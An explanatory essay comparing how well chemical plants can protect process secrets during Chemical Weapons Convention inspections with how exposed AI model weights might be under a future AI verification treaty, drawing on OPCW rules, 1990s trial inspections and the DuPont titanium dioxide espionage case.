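# Why model weights are harder to protect from inspectors than chemical process secrets

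## What inspectors look for, and what a chemical plant and an AI developer want to keep from them

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, bans its members from developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they already have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that members comply. Much of that checking happens inside private factories whose owners have nothing to do with weapons but do have trade secrets, so the CWC has rules on what foreign inspectors may see and what companies may cover up.

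Several proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from this arrangement. AI developers have their own trade secret to protect, the model weights. These are the numbers a model learned in training, stored as a file. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Rules written for reactors and pipework may not keep such a file safe, and the first step in judging whether they would is to look at what chemical inspectors are trying to find.

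### Why inspectors enter private plants

Most ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and one chemical step turns it into mustard agent. The example comes from *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress.

According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a government legal commentary, the treaty counts every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same drum of chemicals can therefore be legal in one warehouse and illegal in another, and satellite images don't show the difference. A plant's exterior also reveals little, because ordinary commercial equipment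 can make warfare agents. Inspectors therefore have to go inside to check whether a plant is complying.

How closely inspectors look depends on the chemical. The treaty has three lists, or schedules, running roughly from chemicals with almost no commercial use to those that industry makes in bulk, and it also covers large producers of other organic chemicals because their plants might be able to switch to something worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the US government's guide for companies, gives these limits:

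| Category | Yearly amount that exposes a site to inspection | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and the like | Over 100 grams | Set in an agreement for each site |
| Schedule 2: significant risk, not made in large commercial quantities | Over 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: former weapons and precursors made in bulk | Over 200 tonnes | 24 hours |
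| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes | 24 hours |

Visits are rare. US regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) allow at most two inspections a year at any site making unscheduled chemicals, and 20 a year nationwide for those sites and Schedule 3 sites combined. In Britain, 66 organisations declared production of unscheduled organic chemicals in 2025 and inspectors visited three such sites, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). They took samples for analysis at one of the three.

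### Routine visits, challenge visits and managed access

A routine inspection checks a company's declaration. Singapore Customs describes these visits to its local firms as cooperative rather than investigative. The company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the site, follow the process lines, look at the outside of the reaction vessels, and review records of what the plant received, used and sent out. They check whether the declared figures are accurate, whether anyone has diverted a listed chemical, and whether the site is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

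Those are narrow questions, and the company can often answer them without revealing anything it wants to protect. The Office of Technology Assessment imagined a plant with a secret catalyst. Its managers could give inspectors samples of the raw material and the finished product but withhold the mixture in between.

A member state that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any site in that state, including an undeclared one. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable. The OPCW must name the site to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival in the country. The state must bring the team to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of that arrival and let it inside within 108 hours. In the meantime, the inspectors can photograph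 traffic at the exits and take air, soil and waste-water samples from a band around the fence.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the first quarter-century of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) observes that states tend not to request one when a great power backs the suspected violator. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). Experience of how well company secrets are protected therefore comes from routine visits and exercises, where nobody has been formally accused of a violation.

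Managed access protects a company during a challenge inspection. It gives the host, meaning the inspected company and the government that escorts the inspectors, the right to limit what inspectors see, provided the host shows compliance in another way. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and insist that sample analysis report only whether listed chemicals are present. It can let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of opening them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room. US companies use much the same methods on routine visits.

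The right comes with a duty. A host that covers something up must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate that the hidden object has no forbidden use, perhaps by lifting part of the shroud or by letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors, for their part, may neither seek nor record information clearly unrelated to the suspicion. (A separate Confidentiality Annex governs what they and the OPCW do with the confidential information they obtain.)

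GAO's *Arms Control* (2000), testimony from the US Congress's auditors, reported that the first seven US companies inspected were generally able to protect their proprietary information. But seven companies is a small sample, and a company may not know what information it has lost.

### What a chemical company wants to hide

In the treaty literature, "confidential business information" covers trade secrets, customer lists, prices and costs. The part that matters most here is process know-how, which means knowing how to make a chemical well and cheaply.

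A chemical plant's secrets are mostly small details of its process. For most bulk chemicals, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, the basic method of synthesis is already in print, and companies compete on small advantages in yield, cost and purity. The study's examples include a better catalyst, the precise order and timing with which chemicals go into a reactor, a subtle change of temperature or pressure at a key step, and a way of separating the product that wastes less solvent. These details may be spread across gauges, logbooks, the layout of the pipes and the habits of the people on shift. Revealing even one of them can do harm, because a small difference in expertise can decide whether a company makes money.

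### What an AI developer wants to hide

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They typically start as random values. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and scores the prediction against the real continuation. It then calculates which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight in that direction. In its simplest form, w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later training on worked examples and graded answers turns the text predictor into something people can use.

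Developing a frontier model is expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, which it treats as the scale of frontier development. But the result is a file that is easy to carry. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and a pocket-sized drive can hold several times that.

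During a challenge inspection under the CWC, the team may check goods vehicles leaving the site, but not people on foot or in private cars. That concession is sensible when the worry is a reactor or a truckload of precursor, which is the kind of thing the negotiators had in mind. It would be a strange one for an AI developer's site, where someone could carry out the model weights on a drive in a jacket pocket.

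Developers also want to protect their training code, their data and how staff chose and cleaned it, and their training methods. These methods include which settings work at large scale, what order to do things in, and which promising ideas wasted months of work. An engineer could explain much of this in a short conversation. In that respect it is more like process know-how than like weights, and an inspection could reveal some of it even if the weights stayed secure.

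### Why an AI treaty might bring inspectors near the file

No AI inspection treaty exists, so any claim about AI inspectors is conditional. How close they would get to the weights depends on the rule they had to check.

Inspectors might be able to verify a limit on computing power without opening the weights file. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes OPCW-style audits of large data centres, with challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that cites the CWC as a precedent, would gather most AI chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors could count chips and read logs there, in the same buildings as the weights.

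Rules about what a model can do, or what people do with it, bring inspectors closer to the weights. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that, before wide deployment, frontier models must be tested for how far they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Checking compliance means identifying the model and running it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping a model's weights in a small number of watched locations so that inspectors can monitor every use.

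The chemical precedent fits less well here. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the difference as a shift from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. Inspectors can answer the chemical question with a sample while the catalyst stays shrouded, because the secret and the evidence are usually separate. A model's weights may be both. If the host conceals them completely, inspectors have nothing to test, so the two sides need an arrangement that allows testing without handing over the file.

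Counting chips can also reveal secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China declare their largest training runs to each other. To check that a run stayed under a limit, a monitor might want chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training workload. The monitor would then learn how a laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process, even if the weights never left the laboratory.

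### Two meanings of "harder to protect"

Model weights are arguably the more exposed secret because they are small, complete, free to copy and usable immediately. Chemical process know-how is partial and tied to a particular plant's equipment and operators, so someone who takes a piece of it still has to supply the rest.

Model weights are easier to protect than chemical process secrets in one respect, because nobody can memorize 100 billion numbers. Reading them aloud at one a second would take more than 3,000 years, while an inspector can remember a temperature from a chemical plant's control panel. An inspector with no device and no connection to the machines could stand beside the servers all week and leave without any of the weights.

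Both arguments can be right, because "harder to protect" can mean either that a breach is more likely or that a breach does more damage. A breach here is any event in which an inspection lets protected information reach someone not entitled to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that every visit to a chemical plant leaks know-how worth $10 million, while one in a hundred visits to an AI developer leaks a model worth $1 billion. The average loss per visit is the same, but few companies would regard the two risks as equal, and governments might not either. Daley expects an inspected state to judge access by its worst case.

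Five questions help to keep likelihood and cost apart when comparing real cases.

A single act can expose more of an AI developer's secret than a chemical plant's. A completed copy of a weights file contains the whole trained model, while a photograph of a plant's instrument panel shows only some settings at one moment.

If an inspector can learn a secret by looking or listening and remember it, confiscating phones will not be enough, and the host has to control what inspectors see and hear. Otherwise, the host can focus on securing the machines, cables and ports.

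Someone who takes a chemical process secret could still need a plant, engineers and a long period of trial and error to use it. Using model weights requires software that arranges the numbers correctly and enough computing power, which is expensive for the largest models.

The owner of a secret may not notice that it has been copied, because the original is still in place. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a chemical company's first sign of trouble is in many cases a foreign competitor selling a similar product at a lower price. An AI developer may never get that sign, because someone who steals a model can run it in private without putting a product on the market.

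A secret's shelf life is how long it stays valuable before rivals match or surpass it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a stolen model could lose much of its commercial edge quite soon. It would still work, however, and an old model may be good enough for someone who wants to misuse it.

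## Trial inspections of chemical plants: what a spying inspector could learn

While diplomats were still negotiating the CWC, governments rehearsed its inspections at their own factories and military sites. EER Systems Corporation, working for the US arms control agency, analysed more than 40 of these national trial inspections. The trials let companies find out how much confidential information they could lose, and many feared it would be a lot. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported a widely shared view that the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement. When the United States negotiated the INF missile treaty with the Soviet Union in the 1980s, it had refused to let inspectors into missile factories and allowed them only to watch the gates.

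### A Monsanto engineer plays the spy

The third US trial took place at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, whose products included an ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup. The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the Luling plant worked. His assignment was to see how much useful proprietary information he could collect.

He looked over the plant and its records. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), he deduced enough about the production process to save a potential competitor significant development time and money. OTA cited the US government's August 1991 report on the trial to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, but gave no figure for the saving. Elsewhere in its study, OTA put the average cost of developing and testing a new pesticide at $25 million over ten years. A rival copying the process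 for an existing weedkiller would save only part of that, because someone else had already found and tested the chemical.

OTA thought the result might be a worst case. The engineer had two and a half days to spy, no regular inspection duties, and looser supervision than his teammates. Real visits are more restricted, and at many plants the whole team must finish its work within 24 hours.

A real spy might be better prepared than the Monsanto engineer, who was new to Luling. An industrial-security expert told OTA that an inspector can learn a lot from a plant if he knows exactly what he is looking for, and that one intent on spying would arrive with extensive knowledge of the site and a list of specific questions. But the engineer worked for the company that owned Luling, and he may have recognised design habits that an outsider would have missed.

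The inspector also saw the plant's records, and OTA did not distinguish between what he learned from them and what he learned by looking around. It considered access to production records arguably the greatest risk in any inspection. He might have learned much less if the host had withheld most of its files.

### Where the secrets show

Newcomers find the inside of a chemical plant bewildering, but a skilled chemical engineer can work out part of the process from the layout of the equipment. OTA listed several other places where an inspector might pick up a secret and described defences for each, most of them cheap.

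| What the inspector can get at | What it might reveal | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping papers and container labels | The type and purity of raw materials, and who supplies them | Cover the labels, or turn the containers round |
| Instrument panels | Exact temperatures and pressures | Tape over a gauge, or put a screen round the panel |
| Residue on a valve or seal | Other products made with the same equipment | Insist on analysis at the site, for listed chemicals only |
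| Piping and instrument diagrams, read alongside the plant itself | Flow rates and other process conditions | Keep the drawings in a locked container at the plant |
| Plant records | Anything from customer lists to details of the process | Keep separate files for listed chemicals |

Companies can also plan a route that avoids unrelated work, train senior managers as escorts and coach other staff on how to answer questions. OTA warned them against excessive precautions, since a piece of tape may work as well as a costly shroud, and covering a control panel can get in the way of the people running the plant.

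Secrets in records are harder to protect. Inspectors may want to compare the raw material a plant consumed with the product it made and shipped, to check that nothing has gone missing. OTA expected that companies could allow this while withholding their most sensitive files, including those on catalysts, reaction times and yields. But anyone who knows roughly how much went in and how much came out can estimate the yield, so some of the figures inspectors need can reveal, or nearly reveal, what the company is trying to withhold.

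Keeping separate accounts for listed chemicals reduces the exposure, although OTA noted that some teams may insist on seeing the other files to check that the company divided them honestly. At the second US trial inspection, the host installed a locked container for documents that the team would want on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

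OTA described a study by SRI International for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body of the larger US producers, on the data that companies were already reporting to regulators. SRI found that a trained engineer could reconstruct a company's technical secrets by combining pieces of information that were not worth protecting individually with what was available elsewhere.

Some companies have more to lose from a spying inspector than others. In April 1997, while the US was still deciding whether to ratify the treaty, worried businesses testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston producer of specialty chemicals, said that an inspector observing one of its reactors would know the product's ingredients, catalysts, temperatures, pressures, reaction time and purification methods, and that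 the company's know-how for that product would be "gone forever".

Johnson's account does not allow for tape, shrouds or an escort steering the visitor past the reactor. He also thought a glance at a reactor would reveal more than OTA reported from two and a half days at Luling. But he usefully distinguished between kinds of producer. Makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene can license their technology or find it in the literature, and they compete on plant size, location and the cost of raw materials. Dixie, by contrast, made small batches by methods it had developed itself and did not sell. OTA likewise thought that small companies with one specialised skill had the most to fear, and that looking alone might reveal an unusual arrangement of equipment.

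### What soil and water can reveal

Shrouds don't help if traces of the process have already reached the ground outside. Chemists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, used the Luling trial to study this problem. Their report, *Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3*, describes a test of how well samples from a building's surroundings could identify the process inside, and from how far away. They tested soil and water for an ingredient used to make the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) and for a chemical formed partway through the production of Roundup.

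Kathleen Bailey, a senior fellow at Livermore and a former assistant director of the arms control agency, presented findings from other exercises at the 1997 hearing. She spoke for herself and opposed the treaty. Her evidence came from a paper by Ray McGuire, a Livermore chemist.

In one early experiment, analysts tested soil and water collected only outdoors, within a few metres of buildings where workers made rocket propellant. They could easily tell what kind of facility it was, and usually whether the propellant was for strategic or tactical missiles. They also identified key ingredients of some classified formulations, including oxidisers and the additives that control how fast the propellant burns, but could not reproduce the exact formulations.

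McGuire described three more collections. One used wipes from machinery and the insides of buildings, and the other two used soil and waste water from just outside. The samples showed which materials the facilities were processing and some, but not all, details of the processes.

McGuire acknowledged a weakness in the propellant work as evidence about chemical inspections. Its sensitive findings came from combining several methods of analysis, many of which would not be part of a CWC inspection. Two exercises at industrial chemical plants are more relevant, because the analysts got their results without such a range of equipment.

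At one plant, inspectors could detect a batch of a certain chemical at least three weeks after production ended. McGuire conceded that this might not be worth much commercially, but he thought the findings from the other plant were valuable. Soil and water from outside its buildings revealed the product and some details of how the plant made it, such as intermediates (substances formed partway through the process) and reducing agents (chemicals that donate electrons in a reaction). A rival's chemists might work out the sequence of reactions from these chemicals.

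Inspectors would not learn from the names of the chemicals in a sample how hot to run the reactor, how long to wait or how much product to expect, and McGuire's list of findings included none of these. Sampling therefore threatens a company whose secret is its choice of ingredients more than one whose advantage is running a familiar reaction unusually well.

### Limits on the instrument

The standard tool for these analyses is the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer. It turns the sample into vapour, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, narrow tube coated on the inside. Some compounds cling to the coating more than others, so they emerge at different times. The machine then bombards each compound with electrons, which break its molecules into charged fragments, and sorts the fragments by mass. This produces a pattern characteristic of the compound, which software compares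 with a library of known patterns, reporting any match.

A machine testing a sample for a nerve agent also has to measure much else in it, possibly including a secret ingredient. The treaty's negotiators tried to keep this extra information from inspectors by restricting the library of compounds the inspectors could look for. If the library holds only chemicals that matter to the treaty, the software can't identify anything else. The negotiators also wanted samples to stay at the site unless analysis there left a question open.

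A restricted library limits only what appears on the screen, and the instrument still takes the full measurements. OTA described how someone could hide a memory chip in an instrument, take it home after the inspection and read out the raw data to identify the company's ingredients. To prevent this, OTA wanted a rule that memory able to keep data when the power is off could leave the site only with the plant's approval. The OPCW would certify and maintain its instruments, and the inspected country would check them before they came in.

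The INF treaty went further and, as Greco explained, let only the inspected side operate measuring devices, at the inspectors' request. That makes it harder for inspectors to misuse a device, but they have to trust the host's staff to operate it properly.

Another option, which OTA discussed, is for inspectors to first screen samples for basic features of chemical weapons, such as fluorine or a particular phosphorus bond, and end the inspection if they find none. Such a crude test reveals little about an innocent company's process, but it also makes cheating easier, because several warfare agents, including lewisite and the nitrogen mustards, lack the elements it would look for. Traces of ordinary pesticides could also set it off.

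Bailey pointed to a more mundane leak, the residue a sample leaves inside the machine. Livermore's research had shown that some remains even after thorough cleaning, so someone could analyse it later. To rule this out, the company would have to buy and keep every part that had touched the sample, at a cost of about $15,000 per inspection. That is a nuisance for a small firm, but modest compared with the cost of preparing for and completing an inspection, which Sterling Chemicals told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee would be at least $200,000 to $300,000.

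When the United States joined the treaty, it added its own rule barring inspectors from sending samples out of the country for analysis, partly to protect commercial secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). Supporters of the treaty objected that the rule undermines confidence in the inspections and gives other countries an excuse to do the same. The rule may make American companies' secrets safer, but if other governments copy it, the OPCW will find it harder to resolve suspicions about their plants too.

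These measures cover only samples the host knows about. Bailey thought a spy would more likely take one secretly, by wiping a surface with a handkerchief or collecting air in a vial disguised as a ballpoint pen. The spy could then have it analysed in any laboratory, using a library of any size. To prevent that, the host would have to control what inspectors touch and carry as well as what they see.

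### How much risk an inspection adds

Bailey concluded that using inspections for espionage was "easy, effective, and all-but-impossible to detect". OTA, by contrast, concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the threat, given the other ways to steal from chemical companies, and that the risk could be managed with preparation.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bailey's evidence concerns what an inspector could take, while OTA asked whether a thief would bother to use an inspector. To steal a particular plant's secrets, a company or foreign government would have to get an agent onto the right inspection team. The agent would need to know what to look for and where, and then find it within the access the host had agreed to. Hiring, bribing or blackmailing an employee would almost certainly be easier and cheaper.

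That argument is persuasive about planned espionage, but OTA recognised that a secret could also leak without a plan. An honest inspector might come across something valuable and later be tempted to sell it to a former employer. Inspectors might also accidentally reveal a secret while discussing their work with one another. And the people best qualified to inspect a chemical plant often come from the chemical industry, so they can recognise a trade secret and have the contacts to profit from it.

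The chemical industry was divided. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the treaty and saw "a reasonable likelihood" that the OPCW could protect the confidential information it held. Senator Joseph Biden, arguing for ratification, said critics had greatly overstated the danger to trade secrets. He pointed out that industry had helped write the ground rules and that US officials would supervise every inspection. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the hearing, replied in effect that the association did not speak for the companies most at risk. It represented 191 firms, and he said the treaty would affect at least 3,000.

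The association's confidence rested partly on the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had visited civilian nuclear plants for decades. OTA reported that no member country or plant operator had ever accused the agency of compromising a trade secret. That record is encouraging, but the nuclear inspectors had tracked only plutonium, uranium and thorium, which are easier to detect because they are radioactive, while chemical inspectors would have to deal with far more substances. The record is also weaker evidence if Bailey was right that victims would seldom know a secret had been compromised.

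Both sides were arguing before the first real CWC inspection, so neither could point to an inspector who had stolen secrets or to a record of inspections without theft. The trials are better evidence of what a skilled person can learn than of how often anyone will try.

OTA's reassurance may also be less convincing for an AI developer. An inspector adds little risk for a chemical company if dozens of employees already know the process and any of them might sell it. But if a developer lets only a handful of its staff copy the weights, and a treaty brings outsiders and their equipment close to the machines that store them, the inspection could become one of the easier ways to steal the weights.

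### How the trials compare with copying a model

The Luling engineer had to piece the process together because, as far as OTA's account shows, no single gauge or document revealed it. Someone who copies a weights file has all the weights and does not need to understand what the numbers do.

The engineer could steal much of what he learned by remembering it. Residues are an exception among chemical secrets, since a spy has to take a physical sample and later analyze it in a laboratory. Stealing weights also requires something to carry or transmit them, but unlike residues, weights do not seep into the soil outside the building.

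The engineer's findings would have saved a rival only some of the time and money needed to develop the process. The remaining work protects process know-how even when every precaution during the visit has failed. Model weights lack this protection because a stolen model is already trained.

Rohm and Haas, a Philadelphia chemical manufacturer, spent more than five years investigating the theft of a secret latex paint formula before tracing it to an Australian competitor. Company officials said the competitor was duplicating the product "molecule for molecule". If the thief had been an inspector, Rohm and Haas would also have had to work out which member of a multinational team had leaked the formula, and OTA thought such a case would be extremely difficult to prove.

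The trials did not test how long stolen information would stay valuable. OTA observed that manufacturers in many other countries used older, widely known processes, which left little for a spy to steal. A newer process could stay valuable until competitors found it or something better. For a specialty producer like Dixie, that might be the chemical's whole commercial life, far longer than the 6 to 24 months in which AI capabilities are estimated to change.

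## The theft of DuPont's titanium dioxide process: what a thief still has to build

Over about thirteen years, Walter Liew, an engineering consultant in California, employed retired DuPont engineers and used a 407-page DuPont manual to sell the company's method of making white pigment to state-owned companies in China. His 2014 trial produced the first jury conviction under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals and Company Found Guilty of Conspiracy to Sell Trade Secrets*. An inspector gets at most a few days inside a chemical plant, usually with an escort. Liew took far more than an inspector could hope to see, but his customers still had a great deal of work to do.

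### A process in the textbooks that rivals could not copy

The pigment is titanium dioxide, which whitens paint, paper, plastics and the filling of Oreo cookies. The older way to make it, the sulfate process, dissolves titanium ore in sulfuric acid. The chloride process heats the ore with carbon and chlorine gas to around 1,000°C. The titanium combines with the chlorine to form titanium tetrachloride, a vapour that operators can condense and purify. They then burn it in oxygen, which yields titanium dioxide and gives back the chlorine:

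TiO₂ + C + 2Cl₂ → TiCl₄ + CO₂

TiCl₄ + O₂ → TiO₂ + 2Cl₂

Running these reactions by the thousand tonnes is much harder than writing their equations, which any chemistry student could do. Hot chlorine corrodes equipment, impurities in the ore form chlorides that can clog it, and the pigment grains have to come out at the right size, a fraction of a micrometre, or they scatter light badly and the paint looks less white.

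DuPont developed the process in the late 1940s and kept improving it. It never patented the process, according to Claims Journal's *China's Inaction Gives Technology Thieves a Shield* (2013). A patent would have given DuPont a temporary monopoly but required it to publish a detailed description. OTA found that many chemical companies preferred secrecy to avoid this disclosure, and that some regarded a published patent as "a license to steal".

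By the time of the trial, DuPont was the world's largest producer of titanium dioxide. In its report on the Ninth Circuit's 2017 appeal ruling in the case, Courthouse News attributed much of that lead to a chloride process that could use low-grade ore.

Liew argued on appeal that patents and textbooks had already given the process away. The judges accepted that publication destroys a trade secret, but concluded that the government had shown the published material was not enough to recreate a plant. DuPont still owned "the minute details and data", a phrase that Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) quotes from the ruling.

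Liew had a better argument based on a factory in Ashtabula, Ohio. DuPont had built it for the paint company Sherwin-Williams, which promised to keep the technology secret for fifteen years. According to *Trade Secrets May Retain Protections Despite Disclosure to Single Competitor* (2017), a legal commentary on the ruling, the plant changed hands several times until a DuPont competitor lawfully owned all of it and owed DuPont no confidentiality. The court held that this did not cancel DuPont's rights, since the law required only reasonable precautions. The competitor also had an older version of the process, fitted to different raw material. DuPont's newer plant at Kuan Yin in Taiwan could take lower-grade ore, which Ashtabula could not.

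### Retired engineers and a stamped manual

In the early 1990s the Chinese government tried to buy the technology, and DuPont asked for $75 million. The Chinese side turned to a cheaper process from the former Soviet Union, which chlorinates the ore in molten salt. It also enlisted Liew, who had already designed an acrylic resin plant in China.

Liew was not a titanium dioxide specialist, so in 1997 he contacted two DuPont retirees, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler. Maegerle, an engineer there from 1956 to 1991, knew how to build production lines for the pigment and had specific information about Kuan Yin. Spitler talked to Liew about what it takes to get a plant running, and Liew took notes. Tze Chao, who worked at DuPont from 1966 to 2002, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage.

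The most important document was a 407-page file of "Basic Data" for Kuan Yin. According to China Matters, a blog that summarised the 2012 indictment, the conspirators passed each other papers that still had DuPont's confidentiality stamps on them. Maegerle also supplied photographs and helped scale the Kuan Yin design up to the much larger plant that the Chinese customer, Pangang Group, wanted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Chinese Defendants Charged with Economic Espionage* alleges that Pangang staff asked for DuPont blueprints as a condition of working with Liew, but no jury ever ruled on that claim.

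A single act of copying could therefore expose a lot, because a 407-page manual on a modern plant reveals much more than a glance at its gauges. But the manual described the Kuan Yin plant, and Pangang was building a bigger one, so someone had to work out which figures would change and by how much. Nobody could have memorised the whole file, but the engineers had the judgement needed to use it. Liew paid for both the file and that judgement.

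Under the US Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions, which cite Liew's case, an employee's "personal skills, talents or abilities" are not trade secrets. Maegerle was free to sell his general competence as an engineer to anyone, but not the Kuan Yin data. DuPont could own the know-how that could be written down, but its engineers took the rest with them when they retired.

### Three contracts and fourteen years

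The indictment listed three deals, which China Matters set out with their values:

| Year | Customer or site | Contract value | Planned yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Chengde Iron & Steel | $5 million | Not given |
| 2005 | Jinzhou, in north-east China | $6 million | 30,000 tons |
| 2009 | Pangang Group, for a new plant in Chongqing | $17.8 million | 100,000 tons |

Liew's contracts together come to almost $29 million, well under half of what DuPont had asked for. They covered design work and stolen data, but the customers still had to pay for the factories. Pangang broke ground at Chongqing in June 2010 and planned to start production at the end of 2012, some fifteen years after Liew first approached the retirees. The FBI opened its investigation in March 2011 and arrested Liew that August, more than a year before the plant was due to open.

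The prosecution described in detail how Pangang planned the Chongqing factory but said very little about how well it ran, which the jury did not need to decide. The Washington Examiner's *California man sentenced to 15 years for espionage* reported the prosecutors' allegation that builders had used the DuPont manual to construct the factory. That is evidence of copying, but it does not prove that the process inside the finished factory works.

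There is slightly more evidence about Jinzhou. In 2010 the company operating the plant told the trade that it had two chloride lines of 15,000 tons each, and that the whole process now ran smoothly after "more than two decades' persistent and dauntless struggle". This was advertising, and the company's own progress can't be separated from whatever help it got from DuPont's secrets. Still, the company admitted to customers it was trying to impress that the process had taken it more than twenty years.

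The theft did not convert China's pigment industry to the chloride process. SMM's *New Breakthrough Achieved in Pangang's Titanium Dioxide Technology*, a trade report from June 2025, put the older sulfate process at over 80% of Chinese production, and the breakthrough it described was Pangang's own work on that process. Ore supplies and existing factories may explain much of this. But if the stolen papers had been enough to produce the better chloride pigment cheaply, the sulfate process would probably have lost more market share in the sixteen years after the Chongqing contract.

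### What the drawings leave out

FBI agents searching Liew's papers found his notes of a conversation with Spitler. Liew, who sold stolen prints, had written that a factory could fail without experienced start-up and maintenance people, "[e]ven with the best technology with stolen prints". Spitler had a motive to talk up the importance of people with his experience, but Liew was writing for himself, and he acted on the advice by keeping experienced engineers involved for years.

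Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave this kind of skill its usual name, tacit knowledge, which means things that people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he recalled watching a new imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. The buyers had bought the actual machine rather than a drawing of it, but they didn't know the things the German operators did without thinking to mention them.

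A chloride plant depends on such knowledge in many more places. A drawing gives the dimensions of a reactor, but the thief still has to find a workshop that can make it from materials that survive hot chlorine, and notice if the workshop gets something slightly wrong. A manual gives a temperature, but a different ore may need a different one. Operators learn which vibrations are harmless and which mean they should shut down. If the stolen design is for a smaller plant, the thief must also find out which parts do not scale, perhaps only after building them.

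Even companies working lawfully with their own equipment struggle to reach steady production. In April 2025, after roughly two decades of involvement with chloride technology, Pangang celebrated a milestone at another of its pigment plants, a 60,000-ton line in Sichuan that uses molten-salt chlorination. According to SMM's *A Side Story on the First Time Pangang's 60,000 mt Molten Salt* (2025), the line had reached full production for a month for the first time, after a record run of just over 25 days without interruption.

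The site also matters commercially, because know-how cannot save a plant if its costs or customers have changed. Chemours, which inherited DuPont's titanium dioxide business, had the original documents and people who knew how to use them, but its plant in Taiwan still stood idle for years. SMM's *Chemours Sells Idled TiO2 Plant in Taiwan to Optimize Portfolio* (2026) reported that the company confirmed in January 2026 that it had sold the plant.

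A stolen process is therefore less valuable than it looks, but still useful. Prosecutors said the conspirators aimed to build modern plants without the slow, expensive research behind them. The manual helped with that because Pangang's engineers could learn from it which of many possible designs DuPont had found to work. They still had to build the plant, but they could avoid designs that would have failed.

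### Chemical secrets that fit on a page

The titanium dioxide case supports the argument that chemical secrets are hard to use, but the latex paint formula stolen from Rohm and Haas complicates it. A paint maker with its own tanks and chemists may need little more than a list of ingredients and instructions for combining them. The claim that a rival had copied the formula "molecule for molecule" came from Rohm and Haas itself, and OTA took it from a 1983 magazine article, so it doesn't prove that copying was effortless.

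The useful distinction is between a secret about what to make and a secret about how to run a plant. OTA listed the main kinds of confidential business information in the chemical industry, and they differ widely in how much work they leave for a thief:

| Kind of secret | How compact it is | What a competent rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of a specialty chemical | Often a page or less | Buy the ingredients and make test batches |
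| Route with the fewest steps or cheapest materials | A short list of reactions | Move it from the laboratory to full scale |
| A better catalyst | The composition is short, the way to prepare it may not be | Learn to make it and keep it active |
| Timing, temperature and pressure at key steps | A few numbers | Adjust them to different equipment |
| Design and operation of a whole plant | Hundreds of pages, plus the staff's skill | Build it, start it up and train people to run it |
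| Customer and price lists | Complete as soon as someone copies them | Nothing |

The claim that stolen process know-how gives a thief only part of what they need holds well for plant designs and reasonably well for operating conditions. It is weak for formulas and fails for customer lists, which are much more like a file of model weights because a thief can copy either one in full within seconds and use it the same afternoon.

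Compact secrets are common targets too. OTA reported a 1992 survey on industrial espionage in which eleven chemical companies said thieves had most often taken customer lists, prices and manufacturing information. A thief can use the first two without a factory. The sample is tiny, though, and firms with a theft to report were probably more likely to reply.

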